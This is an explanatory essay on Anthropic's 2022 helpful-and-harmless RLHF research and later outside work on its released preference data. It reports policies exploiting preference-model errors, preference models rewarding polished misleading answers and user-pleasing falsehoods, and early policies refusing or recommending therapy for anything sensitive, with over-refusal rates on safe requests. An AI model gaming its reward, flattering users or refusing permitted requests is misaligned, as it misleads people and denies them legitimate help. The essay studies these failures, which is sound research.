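For the last stage, the reinforcement learning itself, Anthropic used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy. The requests came from the workers' conversations, with a larger number written by a language model. The policy wrote one reply at the end of each existing conversation, usually of at most 128 tokens. Its reward was:

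reward = preference score − 0.001 × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Bai and colleagues followed earlier projects in using the preference model's score directly, though they saw no good reason for that choice. They thought it might be better to penalise bad replies more heavily, to improve the policy's worst behaviour rather than its average.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the context-distilled model it started as. The developers estimate it by taking replies the policy has written, dividing each reply's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. A divergence of 0 means nothing has changed. A divergence of 3 means the policy's replies are typically about 20 times as probable as they were at the start, since e^3 is about 20. The penalty is meant to discourage the policy from drifting into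 strange text that happens to score well.

The factor of 0.001 makes this penalty tiny. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually stayed below 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected they could have left the penalty out.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this at OpenAI six months later in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that quality depended only on how far a policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop closer to that point but did not improve its quality at a given distance. They warned that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

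### Could the scores be trusted?

A preference score is useful as a reward only if it corresponds to what people would choose. Bai and colleagues checked this in several ways, beginning with calibration. A gap of 2 between the scores of two replies implies that people will choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. They grouped held-out comparisons by the size of the gap and counted how often workers had chosen the higher-scoring reply. The predictions of preference models trained only on helpfulness data matched the workers' choices very closely. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident: they were right a little more often than their scores implied.

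The preference model's scores were less reliable among good replies. When the researchers kept only comparisons in which both replies scored above a threshold, the model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Good replies are harder to tell apart, and the dataset contained few of them. Their scores are also closer together, which makes errors more likely even for a well-calibrated model. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards these high-scoring replies, so it relies on the scores where they are less reliable.

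The preference models also did well on about 200 separate comparisons that Askell and colleagues had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model agreed with the intended answers 86% of the time, while people tested by another research group averaged 75%. But on three comparisons the model confidently and wrongly scored a polished, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One reply apologised for not knowing and suggested a web search. The other explained the Electoral College at length but got the number of electors wrong. Researchers had written both replies, so the replies may have been unlike anything in the training data. Even so, a policy that learned to produce misleading answers like this would have earned high rewards.

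To see whether policies exploited errors of this kind, Bai and colleagues randomly split the static comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained policies to score well on the first preference model and used the second only to check the results. Both scores should rise if a policy is really improving, but only the first should keep rising if the policy is exploiting quirks that the first model learned from its half of the data.

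The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, which were replies it generated during training, not human comparisons. After that, the first preference model scored the policy higher than the second did. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. When small policies trained against equally small preference models, the 52-billion-parameter preference model used as a check eventually gave their replies poor scores.

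The test probably understates the problem. Both preference models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same workers, so they may share errors, and a policy that exploited a shared error would raise both scores. Detecting this requires human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. The researchers asked workers to compare versions of the final online models saved at different points in training. The workers preferred the later versions by a clear margin, but a much smaller one than the preference scores had predicted.

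A surprisingly large part of this shortfall came from how the scores were measured. In training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the workers' tests the models being compared wrote every reply, so the conversations were different. When the researchers scored the workers' actual conversations, the predictions came considerably closer to the workers' choices. The remaining gap is consistent with policies exploiting the preference model.

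### Reward and distance from the starting point

During much of training, the preference score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in score took about four times the divergence. This relationship held across model sizes. When all the policies trained against the same preference model, the lines plotting their scores against the square root of the divergence were roughly parallel.

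Bai and colleagues offered an explanation based on small changes. Suppose training shifts the policy by a small amount x.

1. The KL divergence is zero at the start and positive everywhere else, so the start is the bottom of a smooth curve. Near the bottom of such a curve, height grows with the square of the distance, so the divergence is proportional to x².
2. The starting policy had no training on the preference score, so it is unlikely to sit at a peak or a trough of that score. On an ordinary slope, height changes in proportion to distance, so the gain in score is proportional to x.
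3. Since x is proportional to the square root of the divergence, the gain in score is too.

If this is right, the model stayed close enough to its starting point for the approximation to hold through most of the training. Bai and colleagues wondered whether they could use the straight line to distinguish two possible effects of RLHF, selecting among behaviours the model already had and teaching it new ones. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given divergence.

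Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a version of that guess:

gain in reward ≤ √(2 × σ² × KL)

Here σ measures the spread of rewards among the starting model's replies. The proof assumes that very high rewards are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution. If the starting model writes replies with very high rewards more often than that, larger gains are possible. The limit depends only on the starting model and the reward, so no training algorithm can exceed it. For example, picking the best of 64 replies gives a divergence of at most about 3.2, so the average gain cannot exceed about 2.5 times σ.

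These results all concern the preference model's score, which behaves differently from real quality. Measuring real quality precisely would take so many human judgements that it would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large preference model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller preference models. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

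The small models' scores went on rising, roughly along the line that Anthropic had seen, though with a bend near the start. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold score well for reinforcement learning:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the improvement slows. Performance peaks where log d equals α/β − 1, and training beyond that point makes the policy worse while its measured score still improves. Larger preference models had a smaller β. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the preference models did hardly better than chance.

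Gao and colleagues distinguished two likely causes. The first is noise. If a score is the sum of true quality and random error, choosing the highest scores selects for both, so part of the apparent gain is illusory (half of it, if quality and error vary equally). But noise of this kind cannot make quality fall, because higher scores would still mean better replies on average. The fall probably comes from the second cause, which is that training produces replies unlike any in the comparisons. For example, a preference model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers it was trained on, and keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping.

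The finding has held up fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to newer methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate preference model, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality. The problem therefore persists without a separate preference model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists current countermeasures, including estimating how uncertain the preference model is about a reply, training the preference model further, and merging several models into one.

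More comparisons also help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Allowing more divergence than the data support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation, and collecting more data doesn't help when K is the smaller term. If data are the limiting factor and constants are ignored, going from 160,000 comparisons to 320,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 3%.

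Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that it fitted closely. But for their smallest preference model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. The judgements came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and they leave tests with human judges and fully trained policies to future work.

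### The conflict between helpful and harmless

Preference models learned nearly opposite preferences from the two halves of the HH dataset. Bai and colleagues trained the models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. A model trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other.

Guessing would have been right half the time, so these models had learned a rule that was wrong for the other data. In the helpfulness comparisons, workers tended to choose the reply that did more of what they had asked. In the red-teaming comparisons, workers often asked for something harmful, and the less harmful reply often did less of what they had asked. A preference model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons will therefore give a higher score to more complete instructions for a burglary.

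Training on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data resolved most of the conflict between the two goals for large preference models, which could apparently distinguish between kinds of request and score replies accordingly. The proportions of the mix also affected large models less than small ones. When the researchers gave harmlessness errors ten times their normal weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest.

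The trained policies were harder to fix. At an earlier stage of the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained these policies too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. The policies' scores on red-teaming requests were already near the top of the range found in the workers' comparisons, while their scores on ordinary requests were still in the middle.

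Harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness because the same reply worked for almost every harmful request, while being helpful required a different answer each time. To score well on harmlessness, a policy only had to detect that a request was harmful and reply with something like "I can't answer that".

A good reply to a harmful request would explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". The comparisons gave such a model almost nothing to learn from, because red-teamers had continued each conversation from the worse reply. The preference model learned which replies to avoid, and a model can avoid all of them by flatly refusing.

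More data of the same kind would not have helped. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness requests when training the policies. Bai and colleagues recommended having red-teamers choose the better reply, but this had already confused some workers in early trials. Workers who were trying to provoke a harmful answer and then had to choose the least harmful one sometimes chose the wrong one, so the new task would need clearer instructions. Anthropic later used written principles to address evasive replies.

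In the final tests, policies trained on both kinds of data were much less harmful than those trained only to be helpful, which were far easier to red-team. But workers judging helpfulness alone preferred the helpful-only models. It is hard to say how much of this loss of helpfulness is unavoidable. Bai and colleagues expected some conflict to remain even with better data, since caution will sometimes get in the way of a useful answer.

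Anthropic's researchers also tried a filter for harmful requests that needed almost no red-teaming data. A language model represents each request internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how far a request's numbers lay from those of typical helpfulness requests, and treated distant requests as suspect. Given one harmful and one ordinary request, the best version ranked the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time, without having seen any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, a related method reached 94%. The filter flags anything unusual, so it would also catch innocent requests on unfamiliar subjects, and it can't write a better answer. But it suggests that recognising harmful requests takes much less human data than learning to answer them.

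### Better replies to compare

Preference models were least reliable for high-scoring replies, and most of the early comparisons were between mediocre ones. The weekly updates of the online phase were meant to supply more comparisons between high-scoring replies. In each round, Anthropic mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new preference models and policies from scratch.

RLHF tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so workers comparing replies from a single policy would have seen little difference between them. Anthropic therefore ran policies from different rounds and different points in training at the same time.

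The final preference model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base batch, 70% from the rejection-sampled batch and 67% from the online batch. Accuracy fell partly because replies improved from batch to batch, at least by the preference model's own scores, and two good replies usually differ less than a good one and a bad one. The workers presumably found these closer choices harder too, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect less consistent labels.

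Workers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on static data, but the test was unfair because the online policies were trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings. To control for this, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of the base batch and another on a set of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three batches. Everything else was the same, and the workers again preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

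So the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. But the experiment does not show how much the weekly updates contributed. A third of the mixed set came from rejection sampling, which improves the replies without reinforcement learning. The workers' own contributions also probably improved between batches, which could explain some of the difference.

Gao and colleagues estimated that, if their formula for the gold score holds, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new preference model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final score. Five rounds would add 1.6 × β × d, and another five only 0.7 × β × d. New comparisons counteract the part of over-optimisation that comes from unfamiliar replies, but do not reduce noise in the judgements. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

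### Effects on other abilities

Many researchers expected safety training to make models less capable, an effect known as an alignment tax. Bai and colleagues tested their RLHF-trained models on six standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading, and one of programming. The small models did become less capable. Without examples to follow, the two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, improved on every benchmark except a trivia quiz. When the researchers put a few solved examples before each question, RLHF made little difference to the large models.

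The dividing line of about ten billion parameters describes Anthropic's models, data and tests in 2022 rather than a general law. Nearly all the comparisons were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so small policies were learning from judgements about text unlike their own. This may have hurt them more than RLHF itself did. The way the researchers presented multiple-choice questions also tended to favour large models.

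Programming was a stricter test, because the comparisons contained hardly any code. Anthropic took models with extra training on Python, applied the usual RLHF and asked them to complete short functions. The large models again improved a little and the small ones got worse. But putting the example conversations before the task helped models without RLHF slightly more than RLHF did. This suggests that RLHF mostly made existing skill easier to use rather than adding to it. RLHF did not help when the prompt contained faulty code, which usually leads a model to write more faulty code.

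A preference model could also learn a specialised skill alongside the general ones. A model trained on both the HH data and the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues judged each as well as models trained on only one of them. Combining helpfulness and harmlessness was unusual in producing a conflict.

Honesty also improved, though from a low starting point. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, RLHF closed a little less than half the gap between answering unaided and answering after seeing 50 examples. Bai and colleagues attributed the gain to their instruction that lying isn't helpful, but doubted that human feedback was the best way to teach honesty.

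The results on bias were less encouraging. After RLHF, the models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group in the test, but it was unclear whether the differences between groups had shrunk. The models' associations between gender and occupation closely matched those of the underlying language model. The researchers worried that the training might have changed behaviour only on the surface.

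### Comparison with hired writers

Finally, Anthropic compared its models with human writers. It hired the writers through Upwork, separately from the crowdworkers, based on their previous work and reviews. They wrote both sides of conversations between a user and an ideal assistant. The researchers then removed the last reply from each conversation and had two of their best online policies each write 17 replacements. They used the median reply from each policy, as ranked by their preference model, to avoid showing only the best ones.

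Crowdworkers preferred responses from the policy trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers' responses 56% of the time (about 57% in the paper's introduction). For the helpful-only policy, the figure was 51%. This order is odd, since workers otherwise rated the helpful-only policy as more helpful. Bai and colleagues attributed it to differences between the writers' requests and the ones workers usually made, and treated the writers and both policies as roughly equal.

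Anthropic's researchers did not think the models were as useful as a skilled human assistant. Many of the writers' requests were "softball questions", vague and common enough for a model to handle easily, and few resembled problems someone would really need help with. The researchers expected they could find many questions that people would answer better. For example, when they asked whether five is greater than seven, the model answered yes. When they pointed out that seven is five plus two, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number.

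The judges were also inclined to favour the policies, which had been trained on choices by the same pool of workers, while the writers had only a few examples to work from. In one case, a user asked about the origin of the word "gaol". The writer and the model both gave confident answers with medieval Latin and Old French roots, but the model's contained small errors that most readers would miss without a reference book. Workers can't penalise errors they don't notice, so training on their choices doesn't teach a policy to avoid those errors. Bai and colleagues saw this as a limit of human feedback itself, for honesty and for any other goal where human judgement isn't the best source of information.

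## How outside researchers used and audited the released data

Outside researchers could download the crowdworkers' comparisons, but not the assistants Anthropic had trained on them. They had to train their own, which in 2022 meant fitting a preference model and then running reinforcement learning against it. The reinforcement learning stage took a lot of computing power and was often unstable, partly because the model being trained had to write new replies throughout. In 2023, a group based mainly at Stanford found a way to skip that stage and tested it on three datasets, including HH.

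### Training directly on the comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The paper derives its method, DPO, from this goal in three steps of algebra.

1. For any reward, the best possible policy has a known form. Its probability for a reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then divided by a constant, Z, that makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1.
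2. Z is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the formula can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy: reward = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + β × log Z.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Z depends on the request alone, and both replies in a comparison answer the same request, so Z cancels out.

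What remains is the ordinary preference-model loss, with the policy's own probabilities supplying the scores:

score = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability)

loss = log(1 + e^(score rejected − score chosen))

If β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen reply ten times as probable as it was at the start and the rejected reply a tenth as probable, the scores are 0.23 and −0.23. With that gap of 0.46, the policy in effect predicts that people will pick the chosen reply 61% of the time. Training then pushes the two probabilities further apart in proportion to the remaining error, here 0.39. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could start producing nonsense.

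DPO needs no new replies or judgements during training, so people without crowdworkers could train on the fixed set of comparisons in Anthropic's files. But they gave up the regular fresh comparisons that Christiano and colleagues had found important in 2017 and that Anthropic had collected weekly.

For the HH experiment, the researchers used Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model about a twentieth the size of Anthropic's largest. They did not have the model that wrote the dataset's replies, so they first trained Pythia to imitate the chosen replies, then trained the resulting model with DPO. The final model answered requests from the single-turn conversations in the test data, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the chosen reply in the dataset.

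At its best settings, the DPO policy won more than half of these contests. Neither imitation alone nor the original Pythia with two example conversations in its prompt did so. The only method that performed about as well generated 128 replies and kept the one that a preference model scored highest, which is far too slow for everyday use. Rafailov and colleagues show the dialogue win rates only as a graph, but they give figures for summaries of Reddit posts. DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, and PPO, the algorithm Anthropic had used, did so about 57% of the time.

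The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence than the one on summaries. The researchers tried a public model that someone else had trained on the HH data with PPO, but found no prompt or setting at which it did better than the base Pythia model. They therefore used the best of 128 replies as a rough substitute for PPO, and never compared DPO with a PPO assistant that worked. They checked GPT-4's judgments against human judgments only for summaries, where GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The dataset's chosen replies were also a modest baseline for DPO, since each is only the better of two that Anthropic's models wrote.

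### Llama 2 and Meta's own comparisons

Meta used the HH comparisons to supplement its own when it trained preference models for Llama 2, a family of openly available models released in July 2023. The report, *Llama 2* (2023), lists 122,387 helpfulness and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic, which together made up just under 6% of about 2.9 million. Meta had collected 1,418,091 itself, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had published for training, and about another million came from votes on StackExchange.

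At first, Meta needed the public datasets because its own annotators had only just started. Once it had enough data of its own, it could have dropped them, since the preference models only had to judge replies from Llama 2. It saw no sign that the public datasets did any harm, and kept them hoping they would help the preference models generalise and make it harder for a policy to exploit those models' weaknesses. *Llama 2* does not report a test of whether they made such exploitation harder.

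Meta trained two preference models to avoid the conflict that Anthropic had found between helpfulness and harmlessness. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, plus about 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety set and the public sets. On Anthropic's test comparisons, the helpfulness model matched the workers' choices 72.0% of the time on helpfulness, and the safety model matched them 74.7% of the time on harmlessness. On helpfulness, the safety model matched them 55.4% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

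Meta's procedure for collecting comparisons resembled Anthropic's, with several changes:

- Annotators wrote a request and chose between two replies, which came from two different variants of the model so that they would differ more.
- They recorded whether the chosen reply was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Anthropic had collected similar ratings but gave every comparison it kept the same weight. Meta required a bigger gap in scores where the preference was stronger.
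- For safety, annotators chose the better reply and also recorded which replies were safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the chosen reply was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out any comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one.
- New comparisons arrived every week, and Meta collected them on its latest model before each new round of training. Anthropic had done this for about five weeks, and only for helpfulness.

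Meta's comparisons were also longer, averaging 3.9 turns and 799 tokens, against 3.0 turns and 252 tokens for Anthropic's helpfulness data. They were harder to predict too. Meta's helpfulness model matched the choices of Meta's own annotators just 63.2% of the time, a lower accuracy than on Anthropic's test data. Its accuracy was 80.7% when the annotator had rated one reply significantly better and 54.7% when the difference was negligible, so the low average could be due to a large share of close calls.

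Annotators wrote 27,540 example replies for Meta's Llama 2 to imitate. Meta stopped there because it found that the resulting model's replies were often as good as the handwritten ones, and it had annotators compare replies instead. Anthropic had already relied on people mainly to compare replies, using only fourteen written conversations.

### From training data to routine test set

Other researchers used the released data to test new training methods and build a new safety dataset. RRHF, from 2023, trains the policy so that the probabilities it assigns to several replies follow the same order as the replies' preference scores. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings, so that the policy learns to favour the best reply over all the others, then the second best over the rest, and so on. It combines the four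 published HH subsets for training and tests on each one individually. For the safety dataset BeaverTails, a team at Peking University took crowdworkers' prompts from the separate red-teaming transcripts, generated new answers, and had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They also labelled each answer on its own as safe or unsafe, a label that the HH comparisons lack.

By 2024 the HH paper had more than 1,000 citations, and developers had used the dataset to train over 200 publicly listed models. These figures come from *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit by Khaoula Chehbouni, Jonathan Colaço Carr and colleagues in Montreal. They also surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing the HH paper and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to measure how well a method fits human preferences, or cited the HH paper as background.

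Researchers still use the dataset this way. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for alignment research. After removing examples longer than 512 tokens, the paper has 35,908 harmlessness pairs and 34,873 helpfulness pairs for training. Those helpfulness pairs amount to less than a third of the published total but about 80% of the base batch, and the test pairs shrink by the same proportion. The paper therefore probably used only the base batch, in which case its models were not trained on the better replies from the later batches. Half of its data concerns harmlessness, compared with about a quarter of the published set. Two papers that report results on "HH-RLHF" may therefore be testing rather different things.

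Some recent descriptions of the dataset are wrong. In *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang (2026) attributes it to Anthropic's Constitutional AI programme, a later project in which a model made the harmlessness judgements. Anthropic had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, but Jiang writes that annotators judged each chosen reply both more helpful and less harmful. He also lists coding among the tasks the dataset covers, although the comparisons contain hardly any code.

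These mistakes hardly affect Jiang's results, which concern how quickly DPO converges when the data are split across several machines. He gave each of five simulated users 120 comparisons and kept only the last 300 characters of each text. By Meta's count, the average reply in the helpfulness data is 88 tokens, or roughly 350 characters, so this cut often removes the request and the beginning of the reply. That is acceptable in a test of an optimisation method, but the results are weak evidence about learning what people want.

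### Agreement with the user

The same person wrote the requests and judged the replies, so workers may have rewarded replies that agreed with them. The best-known attempt to measure this comes from within Anthropic, and so is not an outside audit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which reply showed more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, assertive or empathetic, or matching the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the worker's choice from these judgements:

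P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₂₃f₂₃))

Each f is 1 if reply A shows more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they show it equally. Each a is that feature's weight, which the researchers estimated from the data.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the researchers had set aside, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. With everything else equal, even the strongest feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by only about six percentage points.

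A small bias in the comparisons could still matter after training, because reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward whatever its preference model rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these data. They wrote requests in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, along with persuasive replies that agreed with the user. The preference model scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive falsehood higher 45% of the time. The falsehoods were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. Reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 preference model increased some kinds of flattery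 but not others.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the HH data at Meta. They used a language model to find 18,060 examples in which the user had made a claim, and to rate how far each reply agreed with it. The model also judged whether each claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in 39.6%. When the two replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one was chosen 59% of the time.

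| User's claim | Gap in favour of the more agreeable reply (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 |

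Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate. The first and last rows of the table support this conclusion. On invalid moral claims, the gap in the HH data is much smaller than the 23.4 points they found in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' replies. The middle rows fit less well, since workers favoured agreement on contested moral questions about as strongly as on plain facts. The researchers also suggest that a preference model trained on these data might learn to favour agreement in general, even though most of the agreement in the data was deserved.

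How people make the judgements may also matter. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. Those annotators chose among four replies in a project about differences in values, whereas Anthropic's workers played the part of a user. But the requests and the models also differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these factors caused the smaller gap.

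### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had agreed on only about 63% of a test sample. A toy calculation shows what this could mean for the quality of the labels. Suppose that every comparison has one true answer, and that a researcher and a worker each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

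The solution is p ≈ 0.75, so about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. The sample's margin of error is five points either way, so p could be from 0.70 to 0.80. The assumptions affect the estimate more than this margin does. If the researchers were always right, the workers would be right only 63% of the time. If both groups tended to make the same mistakes, such as believing a false claim stated confidently, their agreement would make them look more accurate than they were. Many pairs may also have no correct answer because the choice between them is a matter of taste.

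Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used preference models instead of people to estimate the share of bad labels. They trained ten models on the HH data, each with the comparisons in a different order. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected reply higher on average even though they had been trained on the opposite label. For other pairs the average was close to zero. In one pair, with an average gap of 0.0027, a user wanted help with a running routine, and the two replies were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

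The researchers then sorted the data by this gap and trained new preference models on separate tenths of it. Models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than guessing on the validation data, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing. Models learned something useful from the remaining 60%. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted the comparisons roughly into incorrect, ambiguous and normal groups. Reversing the labels of the incorrect group turned it into useful training data.

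Their 25% agrees with the toy calculation, but it is not an independent count of errors because preference models make mistakes too. Anthropic's largest one disagreed with roughly 28% of the workers' choices, and a model could reject an unusual but sensible preference. The researchers also used GPT-4 to label validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. This shows that the ten models and GPT-4 disagree with the same workers, but not who was right. The team had also used GPT-4 to clean the validation set for its experiments, so some of the benefit of reversing labels may only reflect closer agreement with GPT-4.

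Human evidence comes from *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which people rejudged 100 random pairs from the helpfulness data. Their judgements matched the original label in 69 cases and contradicted it in 13, and 18 were ties. Excluding ties, about 16% of the labels were wrong by this standard, well below the quarter that the other estimates give. The sample is small, so 13 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 21%. The paper's acknowledgements thank only two people for the labels, and those two may have had blind spots of their own. The 63% also came from a sample that Anthropic suspected was unusually hard.

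Min and colleagues mainly aimed to find biased labels automatically. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's errors on a small, trusted set of examples would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. They chose trusted examples in which the better reply was also short, then looked for training comparisons that made a preference model worse at judging them. People checked the 100 worst comparisons and found 47 mislabelled pairs, 38 correct ones and 15 ties. So at least some of the wrong labels follow a pattern in which workers chose a long reply over a better short one.

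Random labelling errors partly cancel out, so they do less harm than these error rates suggest. That is how Anthropic's preference model could agree with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. In the toy calculation, a preference model that picked the true answer 90% of the time would agree with a researcher about 70% of the time, compared with 63% for a worker. Even a perfect model would match only about 75% of the workers' labels in the same calculation, so the 72% that Anthropic's model reached may be closer to perfect than it appears.

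More labels can make up for random noise. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 50 percentage points instead of 100. With half the signal, it takes very roughly four times as many comparisons to learn the same thing. That is a reasonable trade if careful labels cost more than four times as much. Anthropic made a similar bet when it chose a large, varied dataset over stricter checks.

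Errors that workers share do not cancel out, however many comparisons there are. If workers tend to favour long replies, or ones with links that lead nowhere, the preference model will learn to favour them too. Correcting labels also seems to help in practice. *RLTHF* (2025), which proposes having people re-label only selected pairs, trained a preference model on all the HH labels and reversed the 25% of them that the model disagreed with. A DPO policy trained on the altered labels improved more than one trained on the originals, though both beat a model that had only learned by imitation. Averaging over many comparisons had evidently not removed all the harm done by wrong labels.

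### What the harmlessness comparisons teach

A "chosen" reply in the harmlessness data may still be harmful, even when the label is accurate. To find out how often, Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 of the conversations that end in a chosen reply and sorted the replies into three categories. They then labelled a random 10% of the set, about 4,200 conversations, by hand.

- 43.7% were harmful. The model went along with the request or expressed harmful opinions about a minority, and the alternative was worse.
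- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model misunderstood, repeated the request, asked for more information or produced nonsense.
- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for reasons of safety or explained what was wrong with the request.

The audit's five authors did the labelling themselves and labelled each conversation only once, so the exact percentages depend on individual judgement. The overall results are unsurprising, since red-teamers kept steering Anthropic's least trained model towards worse replies.

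The researchers then trained three older models, which had no prior safety training, on the HH data using DPO and the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness data, another on the full dataset, and a third on a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim", "young" or "American". They tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe requests that sound dangerous.

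| Model | Training data | Refused safe requests | Refused unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
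| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

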